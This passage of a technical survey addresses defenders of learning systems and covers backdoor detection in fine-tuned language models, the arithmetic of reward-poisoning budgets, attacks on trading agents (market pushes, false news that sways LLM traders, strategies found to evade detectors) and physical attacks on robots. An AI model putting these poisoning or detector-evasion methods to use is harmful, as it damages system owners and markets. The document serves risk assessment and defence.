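Records of origin can confirm that a downloaded model is the file its publisher released, or that a dataset hasn't changed since somebody reviewed it, but they can't show that the publisher was honest. For web text, a list of trusted sites would exclude the Pravda network but not a malicious comment on a respectable page. Hu and colleagues add that filters would have to catch nearly every poisoned document, and that their own poisoned documents read like ordinary technical prose.

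Inspecting the model itself sometimes reveals a backdoor. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, examined fine-tuned models' weights without running the models. This method correctly identified part of the trigger phrase for 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, but an attacker who designs the backdoor with the method in mind can keep the trigger from ranking first. Another scanner samples text from the suspect model, which may repeat poisoned examples it has memorised. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this idea on a backdoor that responds to a topic rather than a fixed phrase, and only one of 512 samples was related to the backdoor.

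Both methods search for words, so they are little help with a robot policy whose trigger is a shape in a depth image. The amplification attack is easier to catch by watching what the model does, because every successful call makes an outgoing connection to an unfamiliar address. A developer who logs connections or blocks them by default can find the attack without knowing the trigger. A general-purpose safety filter missed the attack, and a language model acting as auditor flagged 22 transcripts, only one of which was a true case.

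## Estimating whether the influence is large enough

An outsider who can affect a learner's rewards may still be unable to change what it does, because the effect has to be large enough to change which action looks best. A reviewer can make a first estimate with simple arithmetic.

### A budget for two actions

Suppose a learner has two actions in some situation. The first earns 1.0 on average and the second earns 0.8. To make the second look better by 0.1, an attacker has to change the difference between them by 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3.

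If the attacker can change each reward by at most 1, it has to alter about 30% of the records for one action. For example, taking 1 off 30% of the first action's rewards lowers its average to 0.7. The general rule is

share of the action's records altered × average change per record ≥ current gap + desired margin

Changing every record by 0.3 would also work, as would changing 3% of them by 10.

The 30% applies only to one action in one situation. Suppose the situation accounts for one record in 1,000 and the learner takes each action half the time. A log of a million records then holds 500 for that action in that situation, and the attacker needs to alter 150 of them. The poisoning rate across the whole log is only 0.015%.

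If the log holds 100 genuine records with an average reward of 1.0, an outsider who can only add events needs to cause about 43 with a reward of 0 to lower the average to 0.7.

In the parcel depot example, the sender of badly balanced boxes contributed 100 failures and 16 successes to a training set of 40,000 records, a quarter of which were failures. That is about 71 more failures than 116 ordinary records would contain. Across the whole training set, the extra failures raise the failure rate by less than 0.2 percentage points, which could change only a choice between nearly equal grips. If just 500 training records show boxes that look like the sender's, the failure rate among those rises by about 14 percentage points. But the events must also affect the two actions differently. If the boxes tip whichever grip the robot uses, every grip looks worse and the robot's choice may stay the same.

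### Exploration, noise and competing data

The share of records an attacker has to alter depends on how often the learner tries each action. Suppose that in a given situation the learner takes the action it rates best 95% of the time and a second action 5% of the time. To raise the second action's average by 0.3, the attacker has to alter 30% of that action's records, or 1.5% of all records for the situation. To lower the first action's average by the same amount, the attacker has to alter 28.5% of all records for the situation.

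These figures swap once the learner changes its preference. The second action now supplies 95% of the new records, so an attacker who inflates its reward has to alter 28.5% of them to keep up the deception, while one who penalises the first action has to alter only 1.5%. An attacker can therefore alter fewer records by inflating the reward of a rarely tried action if the owner is about to freeze the policy, or by penalising the action the learner initially prefers if the system will run live for a long time.

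Noise can help the attacker. If individual rewards have a standard deviation of 1 and the learner has 100 records for each action, the second action will look better by chance about 8% of the time. A small influence may then be enough to make the learner choose it, and the owner can infer little from one wrong choice about whether anyone interfered. With 10,000 records for each action, the second action will almost never look better by chance, so the attacker has to cause nearly all of the shift needed to change the learner's choice.

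Other people's data dilute an outsider's influence. If an attacker causes 5% of the first action's records and can change each reward by at most 1, the attacker can move the average by only 0.05, so the first action still leads by 0.15. With a neural network, records from similar situations also affect the estimate, so the reviewer should include them when calculating the attacker's share.

### The cost of forcing a whole policy

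In a longer task, each action also affects where the learner goes next. In *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) calculate how much poisoning it takes to make an entire target policy look best. Their attacker knows the task's true rewards and transition probabilities, but not the learner's algorithm. The attacker wants the target policy to earn an average of at least ε more per step than any other policy.

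A task with ten states and two actions has 1,023 rival policies. The researchers prove that the attacker only has to beat the ten that differ from the target policy in a single state. For each of these, it can lower the rival action's reward by

required change = (rival's average reward − target's average reward + ε) / share of time the rival spends in that state

If the result is negative, no change is needed.

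Suppose the state occurs in 1% of steps and the rival action earns 0.2 more per visit, with no effect on later rewards. The rival policy then earns 0.002 more per step. If ε is 0.001, the required change is 0.003 / 0.01 = 0.3, as in the two-action example. If ε is 0.01, the required change is 1.2. An attack on a rare situation needs few altered records, but each may need a large change, because a learner that compares policies by average reward per step loses little by getting a rare situation wrong.

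These required changes give an upper limit on how much the attacker must change the rewards. If we measure that by the largest change to any reward, the lower limit is α/2 times the largest required change. α, which is between 0 and 1, measures how much the possible next states overlap for any two choices. When two choices lead to entirely different states, α is 0, so the lower limit is also 0 and is uninformative.

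An attacker who can change rewards without limit can always make the learner adopt the target policy. Changing the transitions may not be enough. If every state gives the same reward, for example, sending the learner to a different state makes no difference. In a simulated task with four states, reward attacks were possible at every margin tested, up to 1, but transition attacks became impossible above 0.85. A customer who can change demand but not the reward can succeed only if the actions they want to discourage can lead to a bad enough outcome.

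Against a live learner, the attacker can limit its changes to the steps where the learner departs from the target policy. For many efficient learners, the number of such steps grows roughly with the square root of the length of training. Ignoring constants, the attacker would alter 100 steps in a run of 10,000 (1%) and 1,000 steps in a run of a million (0.1%). The poisoning rate is ten times lower in the second case because the run is longer, even though the attack is no better.

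### When reward poisoning cannot succeed

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, study an attacker who can alter every reward, but only by up to a fixed amount Δ. For a table-based Q-learner, they prove two thresholds:

the attack fails if Δ < (1 − γ) × gap / 2

the attack can succeed if Δ > (1 + γ) × gap / 2

The gap is the largest amount, across all states, by which the target action's true value falls below the best action's. If the gap is 0.2 and only the immediate reward counts (γ = 0), both thresholds are 0.1, because the attacker can close the gap by raising the target action's reward by 0.1 and lowering the best action's by 0.1. With γ = 0.9, the thresholds are 0.01 and 0.19, and the theory doesn't determine what happens between them. The lower threshold falls because small changes add up over a long task. For example,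 adding 0.01 to every reward forever raises a value by 0.1.

The first threshold is useful to a defender because it also applies to weaker attackers. If an attacker who alters every reward by less than this amount must fail, an outsider who alters only some rewards by less than this amount must fail too. However, the proof assumes that the learning rate shrinks towards zero and that the learner keeps trying every action. It doesn't cover a system with a constant learning rate, which engineers may choose so that the system can keep adapting as conditions change.

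Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards with large gaps between good and bad actions. But multiplying every reward by ten wouldn't necessarily help, because if an outsider can turn a success into a failure, the damage from each failure also grows tenfold.

Limits on the range of rewards can also stop an attack. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022) show this in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* with a task of two steps and two states, where all rewards lie between 0 and 1. At each step, the reward is 0.25 for staying in the first state, 0.6 for staying in the second, and 1 for switching states. The attacker wants the learner to always stay in its current state, and does not change the rewards for staying.

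A learner that starts in the first state and stays there earns 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If it switches and then stays, the attacker can cut the first reward to 0, but the learner still earns 0.6 on the second step, so switching remains better even then. The attacker could instead raise the reward for staying in the first state, but it would have to keep adding the extra reward for as long as the learner stayed there.

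The example shows only that a range limit can protect a task. Rangi and colleagues also prove that an attacker who can both override actions and falsify rewards can force any target policy while keeping rewards within the limit, though few outsiders could do both. The amount of manipulation needed grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes. The attacker doesn't need to know the task's rewards or transitions. Whenever the learner chooses a different action from the target, the attacker carries out the target action instead and reports a reward of 0.

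For linear tasks, the exact test by Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues is to find the altered reward formula that gives the target action the largest possible lead, ε, in every state the target policy visits. The formula must leave the rewards for target actions unchanged, and the size of its weights must stay within a fixed limit. An attacker can succeed with total manipulation that grows more slowly than the length of training if, and only if, the largest ε is above zero. In Rangi's two-state example, the largest ε is −0.1, so no such attack is possible.

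A one-step example shows how shared features can protect a learner. Suppose the target action earns 0.2 in one situation and 0.8 in another. In the first situation, a rival action has features exactly halfway between the target action's features in the two situations, so a linear formula must give it a reward of 0.5. The attacker can't lower that reward below 0.2 without also changing the target action's reward in at least one situation.

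To test the idea on deep learning, the researchers trained networks to find approximately linear descriptions of three simulated control tasks. They collected 100 descriptions that their test classed as vulnerable and 100 it classed as resistant, and attacked each for up to 20,000 episodes. The learner adopted the attacker's policy in 97% to 100% of the vulnerable cases, depending on the task. The attack failed in 88% to 93% of the resistant cases.

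A defender should worry about the remaining 7% to 12%, where the attack succeeded despite a "resistant" result. The same task could also fall into either class, because the networks learned different descriptions of it in different training runs. A "resistant" result therefore applies to only one learned description of the task, and it would be unwise to certify a robot or a trading system from it.

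The exact test also requires the true features, rewards and transitions. A second version of the attack estimates the rewards and transitions from experience, but the amount of manipulation it needs can grow with the number of episodes to the power of 3/4. Ignoring constants, that is about 32,000 over a million episodes, compared with 1,000 under square-root growth. Its guarantee holds only for a particular kind of learner and with enough data from the relevant states. If this version finds no attack, one might still exist.

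### Why adapting to the learner can save time

An attacker with enough influence over rewards may still have to wait a long time for the learner to reach the right situation. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with five positions in a row. Each move gives a reward of -0.1, and reaching the goal at the right-hand end gives a reward of 1. The attacker wants the learner to walk into the wall whenever it is at the left-hand end.

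A learner that prefers to go right reaches the left-hand end only through a run of exploratory moves. It explores on 10% of steps, and half of those moves go left, so each extra position multiplies the average wait by about 19, according to the researchers' formula. In a *fixed* attack, the changes depend only on the current step, and the attacker has to wait for the learner to get there. In an *adaptive* attack, the attacker reads the learner's value table, temporarily rewards it for walking left, and teaches it to hit the wall once it arrives.

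The fixed attack took an average of 9,430 steps to impose the target policy, and the adaptive one took 30.4. The comparison favors the adaptive attack, which could change each reward by up to 1, while the fixed attack could change it by only 0.2. But when the researchers used reinforcement learning to search for better attacks under equal limits, the adaptive ones were still far faster if large changes were allowed. The best adaptive attack took 13 steps with a limit of 1, but adapting gave no advantage with a limit of 0.1.

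According to the theory, the difference comes from how the number of steps each attack needs grows with the number of states. For the adaptive attack in grid-like tasks, this growth is only polynomial (a fixed power of the number of states), provided that there are few target states and the attacker can make changes as large as it needs. For fixed attacks, the proven upper limit grows exponentially, and in the row of positions the wait does grow this way. Fixed attacks may be much faster in tasks where the learner visits every important state anyway.

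The adaptive attacker knows the whole task and sees the value table after every update. Few outsiders know nearly this much, and infrequent retraining also removes much of the advantage.

### Attacks that do not require the learner's algorithm

Several attacks don't require the attacker to know how the victim learns, but they require observation, control or repeated attempts instead. In a later paper, *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues (2021) assume that the attacker also starts without knowing the task's rewards or transitions. The attacker faces a long series of learners, such as personal assistants that each learn separately. It gives the first few learners random rewards of 0 or 1, which makes them try everything, then uses its records of what happened to attack the rest.

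Because its estimates are uncertain, the attacker makes larger changes than it would with full knowledge. The estimation error shrinks with the square root of the number of times the attacker has seen the least-visited combination of state and action, so halving the error takes four times as many observations. The error bound also contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 when γ is 0.9 and 10,000 when γ is 0.99. Long-term tasks are therefore much harder to attack from observation alone. An attacker who can watch many learners beforehand could skip the random rewards, but a single deployment doesn't provide many learners to watch.

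Rangi and colleagues' attacker does not need many learners because it estimates only the rewards. It makes up for not knowing the transitions by imposing a large extra penalty on every action it wants to discourage. This works only if the training code accepts such penalties.

*Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (Sun, Huo and Huang, 2020) describes an attacker that trains an imitation of the victim on the victim's own data, uses it to predict which updates would be easiest to influence, and concentrates on those. The attacker must intercept each batch of training data before the update. *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zeng and Singh) describes simpler methods, such as penalising every action that differs from the one a randomly picked policy would choose. These attacks aim for poor performance rather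 than any particular behaviour, so many outcomes would satisfy the attacker.

The attack in *Spiking Pitch Black* by Xu, Qu and Rabinovich (2022) is closer to what an outsider might do physically. It changes properties of the surroundings, such as friction, and leaves the reward formula alone. But the attacker still has to see the learner's states and actions, and it develops its strategy over many rounds, each starting from the original surroundings. An outsider who can change the surroundings, for example by pouring oil on a warehouse floor, can rarely restart the robot's training.

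| Attack | Knows about the task in advance | Must observe | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rakhsha and colleagues, 2020 | True rewards and transitions | Current state and action | Rewards or transitions |
| Rakhsha and colleagues, 2021 | States, actions, starting conditions, discount factor and noise level | States, actions and rewards of many learners | Rewards |
| Rangi and colleagues, reward-only version | Range of average rewards and noise level | One learner's states, actions and rewards | Rewards, by large amounts if necessary |
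| Sun and colleagues | Nothing about its rewards or transitions | Every batch of training data | States, actions or rewards |
| Xu and colleagues, random-policy attack | Size and range of states and actions | Current state and action | Rewards, within set limits |
| Xu and colleagues, *Spiking Pitch Black* | Which physical properties it can change, and examples of the behaviour it wants | States and actions throughout training | Physical properties |

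An attacker's ignorance can raise the necessary budget sharply. *Learning to Attack* (2026) gives a condition for attacks on contextual bandits, learners whose decisions don't affect later situations. The attacker alters what the learner observes. Leaving out constants, the attack is guaranteed to do damage if

budget > √(T log T) / (average vulnerability − attacker's estimation error)

T is the number of rounds. If the average vulnerability is 0.3, raising the error from 0.1 to 0.25 shrinks the denominator from 0.2 to 0.05 and quadruples the budget. If the error exceeds 0.3, the guarantee no longer holds, though a lucky attacker might still succeed.

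### How estimates go wrong

The most common mistake is to quote a poisoning rate without the size of each change. Xu, Zeng and Singh's analysis of a deliberately crude attack makes the trade-off clear. The attacker subtracts a fixed amount from the reward on a random fraction p of steps. Suppose a good policy earns 60 more per episode than a bad one, and its episodes last 150 steps longer. The good policy then suffers more penalties, and the bad one looks better if

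penalty > 60 / (150p) = 0.4 / p

An attacker who alters every step needs a penalty of just over 0.4, while one who alters 1% of steps needs more than 40. The attack at the lower rate may be less of a threat than it sounds, because an outsider may have no way to cause a loss of 40, and a simple range check might catch it.

Papers define an attacker's "budget" in different ways. Sun and colleagues limit the number of updates that the attacker can poison and, separately, the total change in each. Xu, Zeng and Singh limit the number of altered steps, the change per step and the total change per episode. Rakhsha and colleagues add up changes over a whole run in one calculation and take the largest single change in another. To compare two attacks, a reviewer needs the size of each change, the number of changes, the length of training and the share of records that come from the situation the attacker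 cares about.

A reviewer can also overestimate the harm by counting changed decisions. When two actions are worth 1.00 and 0.99, a tiny influence may reverse the learner's choice, but the owner loses only 0.01 each time. The reversal matters more if the reward leaves out something important, such as a safety risk or the attacker's profit from the change.

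## Financial trading

Anyone with a brokerage account can add to the data that trading systems learn from. An exchange's *order book* lists the offers to buy (bids) and offers to sell (asks) that nobody has accepted yet. A new order changes the book for everyone who watches it, and a completed trade changes the latest price and the day's volume. People can also influence the data without an account by publishing news.

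*Gray-box Adversarial Attack of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Trading Agents* (Ataiefard and Hemmati, 2023) describes a trading policy that takes 45 numbers as input. Forty are the prices and quantities of the ten best bids and ten best asks, and three are indicators that summarise recent prices. Only the other two, the learner's cash and shareholding, come from its own account. Other traders can therefore influence 43 of the 45 inputs, though each shares that influence with everyone else in the market.

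Outsiders normally can't see the learner's position (what it owns or owes), its reward formula or its retraining schedule. They also may not know which orders are the learner's, because order books are often anonymous.

### How far trading firms learn from recent data

*Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms*, a study by the Dutch financial regulator, the AFM, covers firms that trade with their own money. RegAlert's summary of it, *Machine Learning in Algorithmic Trading* (2023), reports that these firms used machine learning widely, mostly to predict prices from order-book data. The AFM describes the weights in such models as "regularly updated", which could mean every hour or every quarter.

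Use has probably grown since. In the AFM's *AI in the Dutch asset management sector* (2026), a survey of 323 institutions, 53% used AI or planned to within a year. The share reached 75% among large fund managers and firms trading with their own money. These trading firms also used AI to predict prices and improve their strategies. The regulator's *AI in Capital Markets* lists harm from self-learning trading algorithms among the risks.

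A reviewer can reasonably assume that many firms train on recent market data, but has to ask a firm whether its system updates while it trades.

Machine learning in trading is commonly used for price prediction, which isn't reinforcement learning. Each training record pairs the state of the market with what the price did next, so an outsider who moves the price can affect both parts. The outsider doesn't need to know the firm's position, because the record doesn't include the firm's profit. The position matters a great deal when a reinforcement learner is rewarded for profit, because it determines whether a price move produces a gain or a loss.

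### Orders change observations, and trades change rewards

An order that nobody accepts changes what a learner observes. It doesn't directly change the learner's profit, much like the irrelevant messages that Lu and colleagues added to observations. A trade can change the reward as well. Two of the three learners in Ataiefard and Hemmati's study used this common formula:

reward = portfolio value after the step − portfolio value before it

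Suppose a learner owns 1,000 shares priced at $50, and somebody's purchases push the price to $50.10. The learner receives a $100 reward for its latest action. If it had instead borrowed and sold 1,000 shares to bet on a fall, the same push would cost it $100. If it had no position, its reward wouldn't change. An outsider who can't see the position doesn't know whether the push rewards or punishes the learner.

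The effect may also be brief. If the price falls back to $50 on the next step, the learner that owns shares loses the $100 it gained. An attacker can have a more lasting effect by getting the learner to trade at the distorted price. If it buys 1,000 shares at $50.10 and the price then returns to $50, it has lost $100 for good, and training will make it less likely to buy in that situation.

When a learning system loses money on shares it bought, the seller gains from the same trade. An outsider can therefore make money while teaching the system to avoid an action. Teaching it to prefer a bad action is more expensive, because the action has to make money for the system, and that money has to come from the outsider or from other traders.

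Displaying orders close to the current price can also move it. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested this in ABIDES, a simulated market with more than 1,000 automated traders. The researchers measured how far the midpoint between the best bid and best ask moved, in units of half the gap between those prices (half-spreads). Orders one price step behind the best price moved the midpoint by about 0.1 half-spreads within a second and 0.5 within five seconds. Displaying six times as much had little extra effect. But other traders accepted some of these orders, and the researchers think those trades may explain much of the movement. Orders five steps behind, which other traders rarely accepted, moved the midpoint by only 0.01 half-spreads within a second, so at first they changed little besides observations.

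The researchers also examined one day of Nasdaq data from 2012. For Microsoft, which then traded near $30, a completely one-sided order book would have predicted a rise of about a quarter of a cent, or 0.008%, over the next second. This relationship is a correlation, and one trader's orders may have less effect. Someone who wants to move the price further usually has to trade.

### How much money it takes to move a price

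Traders often estimate the effect of a large order with the square-root rule:

price change ≈ constant × daily volatility × √(amount traded / daily volume)

Daily volatility is the typical size of a day's price change. If volatility is 2% and the constant is 1, trading 1% of a day's volume moves the price by 2% × √0.01 = 0.2%.

| Share of daily volume traded | Estimated price change | Amount in a $1 billion-a-day stock | Amount in a $1 million-a-day stock |
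|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 0.1% | $2.5 million | $2,500 |
| 1% | 0.2% | $10 million | $10,000 |
| 4% | 0.4% | $40 million | $40,000 |
| 25% | 1% | $250 million | $250,000 |

Doubling the effect takes four times as much money. A reviewer should start with the least traded assets that a system learns from, because a private individual could afford the amounts in the last column of the table.

The attacker can resell the shares it buys, so it loses only part of the amount. If it buys gradually, the rule implies that it pays on average about 0.13% above the starting price. Selling after the price has settled back would cost about the same again. The loss on a 0.2% push is then roughly $27,000 in the heavily traded stock and $27 in the other, before fees and the spread. In the earlier example of a budget for two actions, the attacker had to alter 150 records. If each record took a separate push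 of this size, the total loss would be about $4 million in the heavily traded stock or $4,000 in the other.

These figures are rough. The rule describes the average effect of large orders that traders split up and execute over hours or days, but individual orders can have very different effects. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) cites a large body of evidence that the effect of a trade grows less than proportionally with its size, but the exact curve varies. The square root is less reliable for very small orders and for those that make up much of a day's volume, so the table's last row is the least trustworthy. The constant differs between markets, and part of the price change usually fades after the trading stops.

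The speed of trading also matters. A US trading day has 78 five-minute periods, so 1% of the day's volume is almost 80% of what normally trades in one of them. Trading the whole order in five minutes would probably move the price by more than the rule suggests and attract attention. In a thinly traded stock, the spread alone may be wider than 0.2%.

With 2% daily volatility, the typical price change over five minutes is 2% / √78, or about 0.23%, so one push of this size would look like normal noise to the learner. This helps to hide the push but also means that the learner picks up very little from it.

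### The Timber Hill case

In late 2007, two Norwegian day traders independently noticed that one participant's prices for certain shares moved predictably. The prices came from the broker Timber Hill's automated *market maker*, a program that offers to buy and sell the same share all day and earns the difference between its two prices. Norway's Supreme Court (Norges Høyesterett) describes in its judgment *HR-2012-00919-A* (2012) how the program raised both prices after every purchase, however few shares changed hands.

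The traders first bought a fairly large block of shares at the normal price. They then made several small purchases, each of which made the program raise its prices, and sold everything back to it at the higher price. They also did this in reverse. Over about four months, they made gross profits of 243,000 and 156,442 kroner in 72 episodes. The method worked because few other people traded these shares and each episode took only a few minutes.

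The traders needed little inside knowledge to do this. When a trade completed, they learned that Timber Hill was on the other side, and they worked out the rest from its responses. "After acting against it a few times, you see how it behaves," one of them said, as Information Age reported.

A court in Oslo convicted both traders of market manipulation in 2010 and gave them suspended prison sentences of 120 and 90 days. An appeal court acquitted them in 2011, and the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals in 2012. All five Supreme Court judges found that the trades fitted the legal definition of manipulation, as the prosecutor noted in a later presentation (Knudsen, 2012, in *Robotsaken*). Three still voted to acquit, giving weight to the traders' openness, the small scale of the trading, the limited potential for harm and expert evidence that the market accepted such methods. The lead judge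 reached this conclusion with some doubt.

Nothing in the judgment suggests that the program learned, although people sometimes cite the case as an example of humans outwitting artificial intelligence. Norges Høyesterett treated the program's behaviour as pre-programmed and blamed the weakness mainly on the programming. Timber Hill later stopped adjusting its prices in this way, presumably because somebody rewrote the rule. The case is good evidence that traders can discover and exploit a simple fixed rule through ordinary trading, but it provides no evidence about poisoning.

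A learning market maker might have been harder to exploit for long. Each episode would have given it a poor reward for raising its prices after small purchases, so it could have learned to stop. The traders would have needed to take their profits faster than the program adapted.

### Attacks on trading agents in simulation

Ataiefard and Hemmati built an attacker whose only action was to trade in the same simulated market as its victim. The victims were a simple reinforcement learner, a learner that chose among three learning algorithms, and a system from an industrial partner. Across three market set-ups, the attack lowered the victims' average reward from 0.623 to −0.711 and their returns by 64% to 95%.

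Only 10% to 18% of the victims' losses came from trading directly with the attacker. The researchers conclude that the attack worked mostly by making the order book look unlike anything in the victims' training. This supports the idea that an outsider can influence a trading policy through what it observes, without needing to trade with it directly.

The victims had apparently stopped learning before the attack, so the experiment shows deception of a frozen policy. The researchers trained the victims, saved the best version of each, and only then trained the attacker against it. They write about affecting the "learnt policy" and disrupting the learning process, but they describe no updates to a victim during the attack.

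The attacker also had more information than an ordinary trader. The paper calls the attack "gray-box" because the attacker doesn't know the victim's code or network weights. But the attacker sees each action the victim takes and the profit from it, and the attacker's reward formula uses the probabilities that the victim's policy assigns to actions. A competitor might guess some of the actions from public trades, but the probabilities stay inside the victim's computer.

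Cost is another weakness. The attacker lost 14% to 43% of its starting budget, which was equal to the victim's. The paper's claim that this was less than the harm caused compares a share of the attacker's capital with a share of the victim's profit. If the industrial system would have earned 5% on its capital, cutting that profit by two-thirds costs it about 3.3% of its capital, while the attacker, starting with the same capital, loses about 40%.

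In an earlier experiment, *Adversarial trading* (Miot, 2021), the attacker had a more realistic view of the victim, since it saw only the anonymous order book. It trained its own model to predict the next price movement, then placed small orders designed to upset such predictions. These orders cut a market maker's average profit to 67% of its normal level, but random orders cut it to 71%, so the design added little. The attacker also lost money. This market maker, too, followed a fixed rule.

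### False news and language-model traders

An attacker can use news to influence a trading system without buying anything. In 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House, and US shares lost an estimated $136 billion in value within three minutes. Wang and Saxena (2026) studied how false reports affect language models that make trading decisions in *Fake News, Real Crashes*. Several brokers already let customers connect such models to their accounts.

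The main test agent used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to make decisions about 15 US shares. The attacker could only publish text. False information changed the agent's decision 62% of the time on average, compared with 14% for text that tried to override its instructions. Two short false stories changed the decision every time, on every share. The effect depended heavily on how credible the wording sounded, and stories about the wrong company rarely worked. GPT-5, which was more capable but no longer new by then, changed its decision in 45% of tests with five of the strongest attacks.

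This agent wasn't learning either, because each decision came from a fresh call to a model with fixed weights. Wang and Saxena exclude training-data poisoning from their study.

One of their financial results suggests what could happen if such an agent did learn. When false good news repeatedly made the agent buy, it ended the two-month test about $1,309 better off on average than an agent left alone, on starting capital of $10,000. Much of that average came from one share that did very well. Because the attacker controlled the agent's purchases but not the market, a learner could have concluded that buying on such stories was profitable. In a falling market, it could have learned to ignore good news even when it was true.

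False news could also give someone without capital a way to move prices. Each false story that made the agent buy led to about $16,000 of orders. If 1,000 similar agents reacted together, they would buy $16 million of shares. By the square-root rule, that could move the price of a $1 billion-a-day stock by about 0.25%, and the change would enter the training data of every system that learns from that price. Nobody in this study tested this chain of events, which depends on many agents making the same mistake at the same time.

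### Surveillance, law and the cost of losing trades

*Spoofing* means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, to mislead other traders. Nandi and colleagues note that the intention to cancel before a trade happens is central to the offence in US futures markets. Spoofing is the cheapest way to change a learner's observations, but it is specifically illegal there. Publishing false news to move a price can also break existing rules against manipulation.

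Manipulation through real trades is harder to prosecute. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* describes how the trader Avraham Eisenberg bought large amounts of a cryptocurrency token in 2022, which raised the price that an automated lending platform used to value his collateral, and then borrowed over $100 million. A jury convicted him, but in May 2025 a judge acquitted him of wire fraud and threw out the manipulation convictions because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong place. The judge still found that he had manipulated the price. WilmerHale expects courts to keep supporting prosecutions for spoofing.

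Legal risk will deter many established firms, which could lose their licences. It is less of an obstacle to someone who is anonymous, abroad or mistaken about the law, so a reviewer shouldn't rule out a method just because it is illegal.

Surveillance can be slow. Timber Hill's opponents set off automatic alarms at the Oslo exchange several times from December 2007, but the exchange didn't suspend trading in one of the shares until 14 March 2008. The episodes covered by the charges ran from 21 November to 31 March. A firm that retrained every week would have updated its system about 18 times in that time.

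TradeGauntlet tests two kinds of control in a simulated market. A *gate* checks an order before it reaches the market and can reject it, while a *detector* looks for suspicious patterns afterwards. Nandi and colleagues first gave two language models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, ordinary trading tasks. When Sonnet acted as a market maker without a gate, it accidentally traded with itself in 12 of 60 sessions. Such trades add volume to the market record although no shares change owner, so they can mislead a learner without anyone intending it. Gates stopped all of these trades but reduced Sonnet's completed two-sided trading by about 15%.

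The researchers then used a search program to look for strategies that profit from displayed orders without triggering the detectors' rules. It found some, and the rules flagged none of 2,400 test sessions. A detector trained on similar strategies caught all 2,400 but also flagged 15 of 100 sessions by a legitimate large market maker. The simulator's calm prices made evasion easier. When the researchers replayed strategies found without gates on recorded price movements, the rules raised alerts in roughly half to three-quarters of the tests. The detectors are also the researchers' own, so the results don't measure how well a real exchange would do.

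The strategies that evaded the rules still lost money. The strictest limit on displayed orders may be an exception, because the paper doesn't report total losses in the same way for that limit. The price movements the strategies caused only reduced the cost of their trades, so an attacker would have to keep paying the remaining cost to influence a learner for months.

Losses don't rule out an attack, though. Eisenberg's purchases paid off through the loans, and a rival might accept a loss to damage a competitor. An attacker may even be able to profit from the price movements alone. Tsaknaki and colleagues simulated a market in which trades have a lasting effect on the price that grows much more slowly than their size. When volatility was moderate, a reinforcement learner learned to profit by moving the price while buying and selling the same number of shares. It failed when volatility was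 high.

### Whether traders can influence what a system learns

An outsider who can trade in a market can change what a learner observes and, with enough money, the prices that determine its reward. Individuals can afford to move the prices of thinly traded assets. The outsider can't choose which events the firm keeps for training, and can seldom tell how an event affected the learner's profit.

The evidence that this changes what a trading system learns is much weaker. The systems attacked in the experiments above had stopped learning or never learned at all, and the Bitcoin test of *SleeperNets* assumed that the attacker had memory-level access. Results on frozen policies could overstate or understate the risk to a system that is still learning, because it might adapt to an attack that works on a frozen policy, or it might learn lasting bad behavior that a frozen policy could never acquire.

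A convincing demonstration would limit the attacker to trading or publishing, retrain the victim on the resulting market data, and then remove the attacker. If the victim still made worse decisions than a copy trained without the attacker, the attacker would have influenced its training. For now, a firm that retrains on data from thinly traded markets has good reason to run that experiment itself. A firm that uses a frozen policy to trade heavily traded shares has more reason to worry first about deception.

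## Robots, vehicles and traffic systems

Someone usually has to go near a robot or car, or own one of the machines in its fleet, to influence what it learns, whereas a trader can influence a market from another country. But people with physical access can often affect the reward. For example, a passer-by who jogs a robot's arm can make it drop a parcel.

### Surroundings, sensor signals and uploaded data

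An outsider can change the surroundings, interfere with a sensor's signal, or control a vehicle or other device that uploads data. The table lists what each typically requires.

| Access | Presence | Equipment | Repetition | Knowledge | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the surroundings | At the place, before or while the system is there | Ordinary objects, paint or printed paper | Many encounters, to shift an average | Where the system goes and what counts as a failure | Observations, and the reward if the change affects the outcome |
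| Interfering with a sensor | Within range or line of sight, at the right moment | A transmitter, a laser or something to cover a lens | Every time the false reading is wanted | Which sensors the policy and the reward formula use | Observations, and the reward if its formula uses that sensor |
| Controlling a device that uploads data | None, beyond having the device | The device, plus altered software for false reports | As often as the device runs | What the operator collects and selects | That device's own records, including any reward computed from them |

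The TurtleBot3 robot in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* illustrates the difference between observations and reward. During training in a simulator, it received a reward of 0.22 per step for driving straight ahead at full speed. If its laser scanner detected anything closer than 0.40 metres, the reward formula subtracted 0.6 times the shortfall. A collision gave a reward of −1.

A sheet of paper on the floor changes the camera image but doesn't affect this formula. A box changes the scan, and at a distance of 0.20 metres it brings a penalty of 0.6 × (0.40 − 0.20) = 0.12, which leaves a reward of 0.10 per step. If such a robot kept learning in a public corridor, anyone with a box could lower its reward for driving that way.

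Someone who fooled the scanner could do the same without a box, because the policy and the reward both depend on the scanner. Cars are harder to fool in this way. Demontis and colleagues note that cars often combine cameras, radar and laser scanners so that one can make up for another, and a false reading from one sensor may conflict with the rest.

Altering the reward directly takes much more access. *Disturbing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Corrupted Rewards* (Majadas, García and Fernández, 2021) studies an attacker who knows nothing about the learner but intercepts its reward and sometimes reverses the sign. A table-based learner had to find a goal on a 20×20 grid. The attacks began after 1,000 episodes, when the learner had already learned a route.

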